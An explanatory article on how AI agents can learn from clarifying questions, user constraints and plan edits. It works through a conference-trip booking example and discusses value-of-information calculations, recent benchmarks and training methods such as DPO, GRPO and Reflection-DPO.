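# How agents can learn from clarifying questions, user constraints and plan edits

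## What questions, constraints and plan edits tell an agent

AI agents are programs built around a large language model that carry out multi-step tasks for a user, which can involve searching websites, filling in forms, writing files and making bookings. The user's initial request is often underspecified, meaning it omits or leaves ambiguous something that success depends on. The agent can guess the missing information or get it from the user. It may ask a clarifying question to learn about the user's goal or constraints. The user may volunteer a constraint, which is a condition the agent must not violate. The agent may also show an editable plan, a list of intended steps that the user can change before the agent carries them out.

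An answer, constraint or edit counts as an intervention when it changes what the agent would otherwise have done. An intervention can help the agent get the current task right. It also leaves a record of what the agent did not know or got wrong, and researchers have tried to use these records to improve how agents do later tasks.

### One trip, three ways to close a gap

Suppose a traveller in New York asks an agent to book her trip to a conference in London. She doesn't mention that she has to be in London by Monday evening, can spend at most $1,500, and dislikes overnight flights. The agent finds two affordable flights. One leaves on Monday night and lands on Tuesday morning. The other leaves on Monday morning, lands that evening and costs $90 more. Without more information from her, the agent books the cheaper overnight flight.

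A traveller can end up on the same flight by answering a question, stating a constraint or editing a plan. The agent might ask when she needs to be in London, and she answers "by Monday evening". She might state that constraint before the agent asks anything. Or the agent might show her a plan with an overnight flight, and she replaces it with a Monday morning flight and accepts the rest.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype whose lead agent asks a question if it judges a task unclear. The agent then writes a plan as a list of plain-language steps. The user can edit the steps directly or send a message asking for changes, and the agent does not start until the user accepts the plan.

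The traveller's deadline and budget are constraints, but her dislike of overnight flights is a preference, and she might well take one to save $600. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) builds this difference into its simulated users (language models that play the user from a hidden profile). Each profile lists six preferences and how much each one counts in a trade-off. One simulated traveller cares a lot about the cost of meals and very little about how many cuisines a restaurant lists. The simulated users also have deal-breakers. An agent that confuses constraints with preferences can reject a cheap overnight flight that the traveller would have accepted, or miss her deadline to save money.

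### What each exchange leaves on record

Every exchange includes a history (here, the request and the search results), what the agent proposed, what the user supplied, and what happened next. The records for the trip look like this.

| Exchange | What the agent proposed | What the user supplied | What followed | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | No plan yet, only a question about arrival | "By Monday evening" | The agent books the morning flight | Whether the agent would have picked that flight anyway |
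| Constraint | Nothing | "I have to be there by Monday evening" | The agent books the morning flight | Whether the agent would have asked |
| Edit | A plan with the overnight flight | A plan with the morning flight | The agent books the morning flight | Why the user made the swap |

The edit gives the best evidence that the agent was about to make a mistake, but the worst evidence of why. The swap could reflect a deadline, a dislike of overnight flights, or loyalty to an airline, and the record of the edit never mentions a deadline. The answer names the deadline, but its record doesn't show what the agent would have done without it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CLEAT* that a good result can follow a question even when the same agent would have done equally well without asking. Finding out what a question added requires running the agent with and without the question. This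 matters for estimating the question's value of information, the expected gain in task outcome from knowing the answer before choosing.

Unexplained corrections are common. In *LiveAsset*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 331 corrective or clarifying messages in coding dialogues and found that 135, about 41%, pointed to a discrepancy without stating what the user wanted instead. Their system therefore keeps the original result, the correction and the revised result together, and infers the requirement from all three. If the traveller writes only "not that flight", most of the information about what she wants comes from the agent's next plan and her reaction to it. But that plan is the agent's guess at a fix, so her acceptance shows little more than that the guess was good enough.

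Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a general account of why the evidence differs. They treat every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options. The better the behaviour that an option leads to, the more likely the person is to choose it:

$$P(c \mid r, C) \propto \exp(\beta \cdot r(\psi(c)))$$

Here $C$ is the set of options, $c$ is the one the person chose, $\psi$ translates an option into agent behaviour, $r$ scores that behaviour by what the person wants, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. The agent often has to assume what $C$ was. If the traveller chose between the agent's plan and her own, the agent can infer only that she probably likes hers at least as much. If she chose among all the flights she could have typed in, the agent can infer that she probably prefers the Monday morning flight to all the others,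 including flights she never looked at. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses something close to the first assumption, modelling a correction as a local comparison between the agent's run and an improved one. That seems safer for plan edits too, since a user who fixes one step has usually not searched for the best possible replacement.

The same logic applies to the steps she leaves alone. On this account, leaving the hotel unchanged when she could have changed it is mild approval, but it is hard to know how mild, since she may simply not have looked at it. One participant in a 12-person study by Mozannar and colleagues admitted to being "generally quite lenient on the plans" because they did not yet know exactly what the system could do.

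### Gaps the agent noticed and gaps it missed

An agent asks clarifying questions only about gaps it has already noticed. If it never considers the hour of a flight, it will not ask about it, and the record will contain nothing about overnight flights. A traveller who sees the flight in a plan can object at once. Mozannar and colleagues give this as one reason to show plans early: the user can spot a misunderstanding before the agent has spent minutes or hours acting on it. They also describe edits that correct the agent's method when the goal was already clear. For example, a user asks for a laptop charger and the agent plans to look on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells it. An agent that treated every edit as a sign of an unstated preference would wrongly infer one here.

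Users may also not know the answer to a question. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), a benchmark for travel assistants, defines implicit preferences as ones that the user knows but the assistant can discover only through dialogue. Real travellers are often vaguer than that. Sun, Cao and colleagues interviewed eight travellers and nine professional travel agents for *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (2026). One traveller could not describe the hotels she liked in keywords and preferred to browse until she recognised one. A parent who wanted child-friendly restaurants ruled one out only after reading a review that called it the noisiest the reviewer had ever been to. Another traveller had mentioned a general interest in museums but objected when an AI tool scheduled four museum visits in three days. It is hard to think of an opening question that would have revealed any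 of these preferences. The travellers tried their AI tools for about half an hour each in the summer of 2024, so their complaints about the tools are dated, but the findings about people are likely to remain relevant for longer.

Researchers in product search had reached a similar conclusion much earlier. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2011) studied tools that show users example options and let them criticise those options. Adding suggestions chosen to bring out unstated preferences led users to voice more preferences and raised their chance of finding the item they liked best by up to 78%.

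Clarifying questions are still useful. The travel agents whom Sun and colleagues interviewed constantly ask concrete questions, such as whether a client who likes hiking means paved paths or dirt trails through the mountains. Several participants in the Magentic-UI study wanted the system to ask more questions, and one named budget and diet as basic things it should check. Missing details like these are predictable. Almost anyone booking a trip to a conference has an arrival deadline, so an agent can ask about it without waiting for the user to find the mistake in a plan.

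The two kinds of evidence also occur at different rates. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder's article on a usage study by the AI company Anthropic, reports that on complex tasks the coding agent Claude Code stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it. Logs of such sessions will therefore over-represent the gaps that the agent noticed itself.

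### Help on this task, for this user, for everyone

When the traveller swaps the flight and reaches London on time, the intervention has helped within the task. If she asks for a trip to Berlin next month and the agent avoids overnight flights without a reminder, the intervention has also improved later behaviour (what the agent does on subsequent tasks) for the same user. If a different user then asks for a conference trip and the agent checks the arrival deadline first, behaviour has improved for all users. Showing that an intervention helped within the task does not show that it improved later behaviour, either for the same user or for all users.

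The benefit to the current task is also the easiest to demonstrate. Mozannar and colleagues tested their system on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for web browsing, file handling or code. The system completed 30.3% of them alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had extra information about each task. This large gain applies only to those tasks. The GAIA test did not measure whether the help carried over to new tasks, and the 12-person study was too short to examine the system's memory.

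Zhang and Lin (2026), in *After the Fix*, tested whether the history of a repair helps an agent with a second task. They took pairs of tasks in which an agent had failed the first task, received feedback and repaired its work until it passed. They then gave the agent the second task with the history of the failure, with the full history including the repair, or with no history. On 100 pairs from ThinkingBox, a set of insurance and consulting workflows, the agent passed 23 of the second tasks with the failure history, 67 with the full history and 42 with no history. On 100 pairs from APEX, which covers banking, law and consulting, it passed 45, 45 and 47 in the same order. Every first task in both sets had ended in an accepted repair, so success on the first task could not predict which set would benefit. The no-history condition is an important baseline. In ThinkingBox, the agent did 44 points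 better with the full history than with the failure history, but 25 points better than with no history, and the statistical support weakens when Zhang and Lin group the tasks by family.

An agent can also store a correction without acting on it. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a widely used memory system, Mem0, loaded with users' past corrections, and the agents still violated 57.5% of the preference checks that applied. To test their own method, they let the agent learn from corrections, froze what it had stored, and ran it on new tasks with no further corrections. A claim about later behaviour needs roughly this kind of test. Liu and colleagues distinguish between running the original request again from scratch and running a changed one. Booking the London trip again shows whether the agent kept the correction, but only booking the Berlin trip shows whether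 it can tell where the correction applies.

Showing that an agent has improved for all users requires yet another kind of evidence, because one traveller's dislike of overnight flights is not evidence that the next traveller dislikes them. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) note that a developer can collect edits from one person to personalise a model or from many people to learn general preferences, and that the model's later users may not be the people who supplied the edits. A convincing test of general improvement therefore uses people whose interventions the agent has never seen.

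### From a record to a change in behaviour

The simplest way to apply a user's intervention to later tasks is to store it as text that the agent rereads. Magentic-UI can turn a finished task into a saved plan, which the user can run again or attach to a new request. The model doesn't change, so the stored text helps only if the agent finds the right part and acts on it.

An agent can also infer a goal or rule. It might conclude from the flight swap that this traveller wants daytime flights unless the saving is large. The agent may store the rule as text, like a transcript, but the rule also covers cases the traveller never mentioned and can be wrong about them.

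The remaining route is to change the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output. This changes the policy, the rule for choosing the agent's next action based on the interaction so far. The agent then needs no note, and the change affects everyone who uses that model unless the developer keeps a separate version for each person.

Misra and colleagues show that a single edit can be used for three kinds of training. Each record contains a context, the agent's response and the user's edited version. For the trip, these are the request with its search results, the plan with the overnight flight and the plan with the morning flight.

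Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce target outputs, so it makes the edited plan more probable in that context. It treats the edited plan as the right answer, although the traveller may have fixed only the worst part of the original. Preference training teaches a model to favour the better of two outputs, so it requires only that the edited plan be better than the original. One common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the edited plan relative to the original, measuring both against a reference copy of the model.

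Reinforcement learning scores a model's outputs and trains the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. With edits, the score can be a penalty called the edit cost, which measures how much the user had to change, such as the edit distance between the agent's version and the user's. With questions, the score is more often the outcome of the whole task, which the developer observes by sampling rollouts, or runs of the agent from a given point to the end of the task.

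Several later methods build on group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each rollout against others from the same starting point. Huang and colleagues write the score, called the advantage, as

$$A_i = \frac{U_i - \bar{U}}{s_U + \delta}$$

where $U_i$ is the outcome of rollout $i$, $\bar{U}$ and $s_U$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group, and $\delta$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Say the agent attempts the London booking four times and gets it right twice, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the successful runs score about +1 and the failed runs about −1, and training shifts the policy towards what the agent did in the successful ones. If all four runs succeed, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing. The advantage also belongs to the run as a whole. A question that the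 agent asked along the way to a successful booking gets the same credit as the booking itself, whether or not the answer made any difference.

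## Deciding whether a question is worth asking

Before asking a question, an agent can estimate whether the answer is likely to make a difference. It can calculate the question's value of information, which is the expected utility of the best choice after the answer minus the expected utility of the best choice now. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the user.

Suppose the traveller next needs a flight to Berlin, and the agent has found an early flight and a late one. The agent estimates a 0.4 chance that she has a morning deadline. The early flight arrives in time for any deadline but means getting up at four, so it is worth 0.8 either way. The late flight is worth 1.0 if she has no deadline and 0 if she has one.

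Suppose an agent is booking a flight for a user who has a deadline with probability 0.4. The early flight is worth 0.8 either way, while the late flight is worth 1.0 if she has no deadline and 0 if she does. If the agent books now, it should choose the early flight, because the late one has an expected value of only 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.6. If it asks first, it can book the early flight when she has a deadline and the late flight when she doesn't, which raises the expected value from 0.8 to 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.92. The agent should ask if the inconvenience to the user is less than this gain of 0.12.

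All of that 0.12 comes from the case where she has no deadline. If she has one, the agent books the flight it would have booked anyway, so her answer is not an intervention.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write the same calculation for any question $q$ with possible answers $y$. In slightly condensed form it is

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid q)\,\max_{a} \mathbb{E}[U(\theta,a) \mid y] \;-\; \max_{a} \mathbb{E}[U(\theta,a)]$$

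where $\theta$ is what the user really wants, $a$ is an action the agent could take, and $U(\theta,a)$ is the utility of that action. The agent subtracts a cost $c$ for the user's time and effort, asks the question with the highest net value, and acts without asking if no question has a positive one.

### From decision analysis to clarifying questions

The idea comes from decision analysis, where Ronald Howard set it out in *Information Value Theory* (1966). Dong and colleagues also credit Raiffa and Schlaifer's work from 1961.

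*Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) applies the expected value of perfect information, drawn from a 1970 paper by Avriel and Williams, to clarifying questions. It uses help requests from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. In one example, a user wants help configuring environment variables on Ubuntu. Asking for the make of her wifi card is pointless because no answer would help. Asking whether she runs one exact version of the system and kernel is nearly as bad, since she will probably say no and the helper will have learned little. Asking which version she runs is better, because any likely answer helps.

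Rao and Daumé's model finds the ten posts most similar to the given one and takes its candidate questions and answers from what people asked and replied there. It scores each question by adding up the usefulness of its possible answers, weighted by how likely each answer is. An answer's usefulness is how complete the post would be with that answer added. The score does not subtract the value of the post as it stands. This does not affect the ranking, because the same amount would come off every question about that post, but it means an agent cannot use the score to decide whether to ask anything at all.

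Rao and Daumé's model made modest gains. They trained it on posts from a set of about 77,000, each paired with a question and an answer, and had experts judge the candidate questions for 500 posts. For 27.7% of posts, the model's first choice was a question that at least one of two experts had picked as best, compared with 25.2% for a neural network with the same inputs and 17.5% for a random order. When they removed the question actually asked about each post from the candidates, the differences between the neural models were no longer statistically significant. The experts seldom agreed on a single best question, though they agreed much more on which questions were reasonable.

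### Information that changes no decision

A question can greatly reduce uncertainty and still not help an agent decide. Suppose both Berlin flights are with the same airline, and the traveller is equally likely to prefer that airline or its rival. Asking which she prefers would yield one bit of information, the most a question with two possible answers can. But she will fly with the same airline whatever she says, so her answer has no decision value for this booking.

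Sheridan's *Reflections on information and information value* (1995) describes two measures of information. Claude Shannon's is how much a message reduces uncertainty. Howard's is how much more someone can gain by acting with the knowledge than without it. Van Rooij's *Comparing Questions and Answers* compares measures of both kinds.

The two can disagree even about a question that does bear on the decision. The following figures keep the utilities of the Berlin flights and change only the chance of a morning deadline:

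| Chance of a deadline | Best booking without asking | Information gain (bits) | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Late flight | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | Either | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | Early flight | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | Early flight | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | Early flight | 0.72 | 0.04 |

Information gain is highest at a probability of 0.5, where the agent is least sure about the deadline, but the value of information is highest at 0.2, where the agent is least sure which flight to book. The agent is equally uncertain about the deadline at 0.2 and 0.8, yet the answer is worth four times as much at 0.2.

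Information gain has one big practical advantage, which is that nobody has to put a utility on each outcome. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, used it to train a small model that asks questions on behalf of a separate agent. Their reward for a question $Q$ with answer $A$ is

$$R = \frac{1}{L}\left[\log P(G^* \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G^* \mid x)\right]$$

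where $G^*$ is a text of the user's true goal, $L$ is its length in tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and $x$ is the history so far. A question earns a reward if the exchange makes the true goal more probable to the model. Staying silent earns zero. The reward depends on knowing the true goal, which a simulated user has and a developer watching real users does not.

Deng and colleagues tested it on retail and airline customer-service tasks. The average success rate across five agents rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with about 0.3 extra steps per task. So information gain can be a decent substitute for decision value, at least in a benchmark. The two measures are probably closer in benchmarks than with real users, because benchmark goals probably contain few details as irrelevant to the decision as the airline preference.

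Asking questions can lower a language model agent's success, because language models are not very good at ignoring information. In theory, a truthful answer can never lower expected utility, since the agent is free to ignore it. When Deng and colleagues had an untrained model ask the questions, average success fell slightly, to 23.0%. In a separate test, success stopped improving once they raised the maximum number of questions above 16. They suspect that the extra dialogue distracts the agent.

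### Calculating the value with a language model

Dong and colleagues get every quantity except the utilities and the cost from a language model. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. It proposes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no, and predicts how the user would answer under each possibility. Then it adds each imagined answer to the conversation and re-estimates the probabilities. The agent uses these estimates to work out how well it could choose after each answer.

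A common alternative is to ask whenever the model's confidence falls below a threshold, but a confidence threshold doesn't account for the stakes. Dong and colleagues built a test in which the stakes differ, with 1 point for naming the right animal and 10 for naming the right disease. Suppose the agent is 80% sure in both cases and one more answer would make it certain. That answer would raise the expected score by 0.2 points for the animal and 2 points for the disease. If asking a question deducts half a point, the agent should guess the animal and ask about the disease, but any single threshold would have it ask in both cases or in neither.

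Dong and colleagues also tested the method on choosing flights and on shopping requests with details removed. Across the tasks and several penalties for asking a question, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The models were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025. Dong and colleagues call the method parameter-free. It has no threshold to tune, but someone still has to decide how heavily to penalize each question and that a disease counts ten times as much as an animal. The method also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a pair of questions that are useful together but useless separately. *CLEAT* instead learns the value of questions from training runs.

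### An answer that lasts for three trips

Knowing about a deadline in Berlin helps the agent plan only one trip. Suppose the agent could instead ask about a standing preference, whether the traveller always wants to arrive before the working day starts. If she will make three such trips, with the same probabilities and utilities as before, the answer is worth 0.12 on each, or 0.36 in total.

If asking the question carries a penalty of 0.2, asking it for one trip gives a net loss of 0.08, but using the answer three times gives a net gain of 0.16. An agent with no memory should never ask this question, because it would incur the penalty every time.

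The sum depends on several assumptions:

- All three trips take place and offer the same kind of choice.
- The traveller answers accurately and doesn't change her mind.
- The agent would not have learned the preference some other way, for instance from a complaint after the first trip.
- The agent finds the stored answer and applies it on both later trips.

The last of these is the least certain. If the agent applies the answer on each later trip with probability $m$, the total value is $0.12 + 0.24m$, and the question is worth asking only if $m$ is above one third. The agents in *TellOnce* respected stored corrections 42.5% of the time. At that rate, the total value would be about 0.22, barely above the 0.20 needed to justify asking.

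The same reasoning can justify asking the airline question. The answer is of no use for the Berlin trip, but a later trip may offer a choice of airlines. Under Dong and colleagues' rule, an agent would skip the question because they score only the action at the end of the current dialogue. Deng and colleagues' reward also covers only the goal of the current task. Neither study tests whether an answer helps with a later task.

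### When the answer arrives

So far the agent has asked before doing anything. In a long task it can also ask halfway through, when it knows more about the problem but may have built on a wrong guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express the second effect as a limit:

$$\mathrm{VoI}_d(t) \le \mathrm{VoI}_d(0)\,(1 - C_d(t))$$

Here $d$ is the kind of missing information, and $C_d(t)$ is the share of the agent's actions up to time $t$ that depended on it. The limit assumes the agent cannot undo those actions.

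Gulati and colleagues gave agents 84 tasks with some information missing, then supplied it partway through in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions that the same model normally needed with full instructions. The agents could not ask questions, so their skill at noticing gaps did not affect the results. For comparison, the researchers also ran each task with full instructions and with the information missing throughout. They tested four models and ran each one three times in each condition, for just over 6,000 runs.

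The tasks came from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which has short tool-use tasks, SWE-Bench Pro, which has code repairs, and TheAgentCompany, which has office work in a simulated firm. These are the clearest results, as the share of cases in which at least one of three runs succeeded:

| When the information arrived | MCP-Atlas, goal | MCP-Atlas, input | SWE-Bench Pro, goal | SWE-Bench Pro, input | SWE-Bench Pro, constraint |
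|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start (full instructions) | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| After 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal early was nearly as good as having it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30% of the way through the task. One task asked for data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, and without further instructions the models produced JSON, which is meant for programs. When told at 10% to use CSV, an agent wrote the right file the first time. At 50%, two of the three models had to discard several steps, and by 90% all three had finished the wrong file.

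Learning about a missing input late, such as which database table to use, does less harm because the agent can often find it by looking around. For the same reason, an agent that asks about the table before opening the database may be taking up the user's time with a question it could have answered itself.

Gulati and colleagues' results don't support the claim in their abstract that any clarification after the midpoint does worse than none. On SWE-Bench Pro, even an answer given 90% of the way through a task was better than no answer for all four kinds of missing information. The only clear case of an answer doing worse than none was for missing inputs on MCP-Atlas at 90%, and the MCP-Atlas groups are small, with 18 combinations of task and model for goals and 28 for inputs. Some early answers on SWE-Bench Pro led to better results than full instructions, which Gulati and colleagues attribute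 to chance and perhaps to the message being easier to notice than the same words in a long prompt. Earlier clarification does look better overall, but how quickly its value fades seems to depend heavily on the task.

Gulati and colleagues also recorded when agents choose to ask questions, in 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany with a tool for questioning a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, at about the halfway point. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, although the prompt included a warning that critical information might be missing. Gulati and colleagues conclude that the models ask too late about goals, but their estimate of when goal questions are useful comes mainly from another benchmark, MCP-Atlas. On TheAgentCompany, supplying the goal 10% of the way through gave a success rate of 0.11, against 0.12 for never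 supplying it, so there is little evidence that asking sooner would have helped in those sessions.

### Missing goals, context and constraints

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) divided missing information in a similar way and tested newer models. They adapted 48 computer tasks and wrote seven versions of each. One version was complete, and in the other six the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. They ran each version three times with five models in each of four harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and its use of tools), for a total of 20,160 runs.

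They scored completion and compliance separately. A run completes the task if it produces the required result by the required steps, and it complies if it breaks none of the constraints in the complete version, including any that the agent never saw. Success requires both. The observed rates are below in percent, with the estimated gain from clarification in percentage points in brackets:

| Version | Completion | Compliance | Success |
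|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 (+6.6) | 94.3 (+0.7) | 25.0 (+6.6) |
| Goal missing | 13.8 (+24.2) | 92.5 (+0.3) | 12.5 (+24.1) |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 (+6.4) | 91.7 (+0.5) | 27.8 (+6.6) |
| Context missing | 21.0 (+9.6) | 91.9 (+0.7) | 19.4 (+9.6) |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 (+1.1) | 46.6 (+4.2) | 33.7 (+3.1) |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 (+1.3) | 4.7 (+4.7) | 0.0 (+3.2) |

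Averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, completion rises by an estimated 15.4 points for goals, 8.0 for context and 1.2 for constraints. Compliance rises by 4.5 points for constraints.

No agent in the experiment ever received an answer. Huang and colleagues recorded which runs included a request for clarification, then replaced the result of each such run with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task:

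$$J^{\text{clar}} = (1 - C)\,J + C\,F$$

$J$ is the observed result, $C$ is 1 if the agent asked a question during the run and 0 if it did not, and $F$ is the average result on the complete version. Suppose an agent fails all four of its runs but asks a question in one of them, and it succeeds in 80% of its runs on the complete version. Its estimated success rate is 20%, because the run with the question counts as 0.8 and the other three count as 0.

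The gain from asking therefore depends on how often agents ask as well as on how useful the information is. Supplying the constraints at the start raises compliance from 4.7% to 98.7%, but the estimated gain from asking about them is under five points, largely because agents rarely ask when constraints are unclear. An agent can finish the whole job without running into a rule it was never given, so nothing prompts it to ask. A missing goal is much harder to overlook. Agents did worse with a missing goal than with an ambiguous one, but once asking is taken into account, estimated success is 36.6% with a missing goal and 31.6% with an ambiguous one. This is probably because an agent with an ambiguous goal can pick one reading and carry on without asking.

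The estimates probably overstate the value of the questions that agents did ask. They depend on the assumptions that any request, however badly aimed, returns all the missing information and that the agent then performs as if it had known it from the start. Gulati and colleagues' results on late answers make the second assumption doubtful. Only a test with real replies would show how much of the estimated gain remains.

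How often agents asked also depended on the harness, and it varied more between harnesses than between models. Agents asked in 26.6% of the underspecified runs with NullClaw, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three harnesses. A developer can apparently change how often an agent asks by changing the harness, without retraining the model.

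## Training agents to ask better questions

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps of a run deserve credit for its outcome. GRPO gives every step the same credit, so an agent that asks a traveller which airline she prefers and then books the right flight becomes more likely to ask about airlines, even if the answer didn't help. Over enough runs, this undeserved credit should cancel out, because the question will also appear in failed runs. But long tasks take a lot of compute to run, and with only a few runs per task, the signal for any one question is mostly noise.

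An agent may succeed more often after training because it asks better questions, makes better use of the answers, or handles tasks better without asking anything. A higher success rate alone doesn't show which of these it learned. Training methods differ in what they reward, and their tests differ in which of these improvements they can detect. All the methods in this section change a model's weights, and none stores what a particular traveller said.

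### Pairs of replies

Preference training on an underspecified request may compare a guess with a clarifying question, but any benefit of the question appears only some turns later. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, simulated those later turns and based the preference labels on them. These labels record only which reply was preferred, so a question that prevented the task from failing counts no more than one that barely helped.

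*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents action-based contrastive self-training (ACT), which uses pairs of good and bad replies that differ in whether the agent asks or answers. In one example, a user asks for the recorded investment for the Americas, and the table lists 3,419 under lease receivables and 6,726 under loan receivables. The agent should ask which one the user means. The good reply comes from an existing dataset of conversations, and a language model writes a bad one that takes the opposite action, in this case answering straight away.

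During training, ACT replaces these replies with the model's own. A classifier decides whether each reply is a question or an answer. If the model took the wrong action, its reply becomes the new losing example. If it took the right one, a simulated user responds to any questions until the model gives an answer. The whole exchange becomes the new winning example if that answer is close enough to the correct one, and the new losing example if it isn't.

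A good question loses if the model's final answer is bad, so ACT trains the model to use the user's replies as well as to ask for them. But the dataset determines whether the model should have asked. If the dataset calls for a question and the model answers correctly without one, its response still loses. ACT's scores for final answers reflect both better asking and better use of the user's replies, and don't show how much each contributed.

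ACT needs examples of when to ask. *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) generated such examples with a model that could already see what the user wanted. In the ADAPT benchmark, an agent prepares breakfast in a household simulated in text. It has eight tasks, such as making an omelette, and 16 simulated users with about 14 preferences each, of which five or six apply to a typical task. A user might want non-dairy milk, iced tea, or cereal in the bowl before the milk. The agent can ask open-ended questions, and short programs check its actions against each preference.

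Their training method, Reflection-DPO, pairs a teacher model that sees the preferences with a student model that doesn't. Suppose the student serves plain cereal where the teacher would have added almonds. The student can't learn much from this correction, because nothing in its history mentions almonds. The method therefore prompts the student to write a question that might have helped, such as whether the user wants any toppings, and measures how useful the question is:

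$$\Delta_q = P(a^t \mid q, x) - P(a^t \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the history, $q$ is the question, $a^t$ is the teacher's action and $P$ is the probability that the student gives to that action. If the question raises this probability enough, the question becomes the winning example and the student's original action becomes the losing one. If the student already rated the teacher's action above its own, no question is needed and the teacher's action is the winning example. The formula includes the question but not the user's reply, so a question might score well just by mentioning almonds.

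Patel and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B on 12 of the users and tested it on the other four, rotating the users between the two groups. The tasks stayed the same, but the kitchens were new. These are the results for unseen users:

| Agent | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the teacher's actions, with no reflection step | 16.5% | 0.9 |
| Untrained, never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
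| Untrained | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| Untrained, prompted to reason before each action | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Untrained, asks before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| Teacher, sees the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

The student satisfied 44.1% of preferences for the users it had trained on, barely more than for new users, so it had learned to ask about preferences rather than just memorising them. Without the reflection step, the student did much worse than an agent that never asked, presumably because copying a better-informed teacher taught it to act on preferences it had no way of knowing.

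It is less clear whether the questions got better, because the trained agent also asks four times as many. If the share of preferences satisfied rose linearly with the number of questions, from the untrained agent to the one that asks before every action, an agent asking 9.5 questions would satisfy about 40% of preferences. Reflection-DPO satisfies only slightly more. The study shows that training can make an agent ask more and that new users benefit, but it gives only weak evidence that the questions improve. It doesn't separately measure how well agents use the answers, although they could clearly do this better. Even the teacher, which knew every preference, failed to satisfy about a third of them, sometimes because it toasted the bread but didn't butter it.

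Patel and colleagues did not penalise the agent for asking questions, and they acknowledge that it asks more than it needs to. They leave it to future work to have the agent ask fewer questions by remembering what the same user said before.

### Scoring the question itself

A reward can also give each question a score of its own. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, base the score on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. Their method, CIGAsk, calculates

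$$\mathrm{IG}_t = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h_t) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h_t \setminus u_t)$$

where $y^*$ is the correct answer, $h_t$ is the history up to and including the user's reply $u_t$, and $h_t \setminus u_t$ is the same history with the reply removed. A frozen copy of the model supplies the probabilities.

In one example, a user asks for an operating loss carryforward from a table that covers both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asks for "more context", the user more or less repeats the request, and the model gives a wrong figure. The trained model asks which period the user means, learns that it is 2019 and gives the right figure.

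The reward that Deng and colleagues use in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* measures the probability of the user's whole goal, while CIGAsk's measures the probability of the correct answer. Under CIGAsk, learning about an airline preference that doesn't affect the answer should therefore earn little or no reward.

An agent can't learn to start asking from the reply score, because a run without a question has no reply to score. Li and colleagues therefore add a reward that depends on whether the dataset labels the request as ambiguous. For an ambiguous request, the agent gains 0.3 if it asks and loses 0.3 if it doesn't. For a clear request, it loses 0.3 if it asks and gets nothing extra if it doesn't. Another reward, for the final answer, uses an F1 score that runs from 0 to 1 and measures word overlap with the correct answer.

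They tested the parts on PACIFIC, a set of conversations about financial tables and text, with a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Rewards in training | F1 | F1 where the agent asked | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Without the reply score | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
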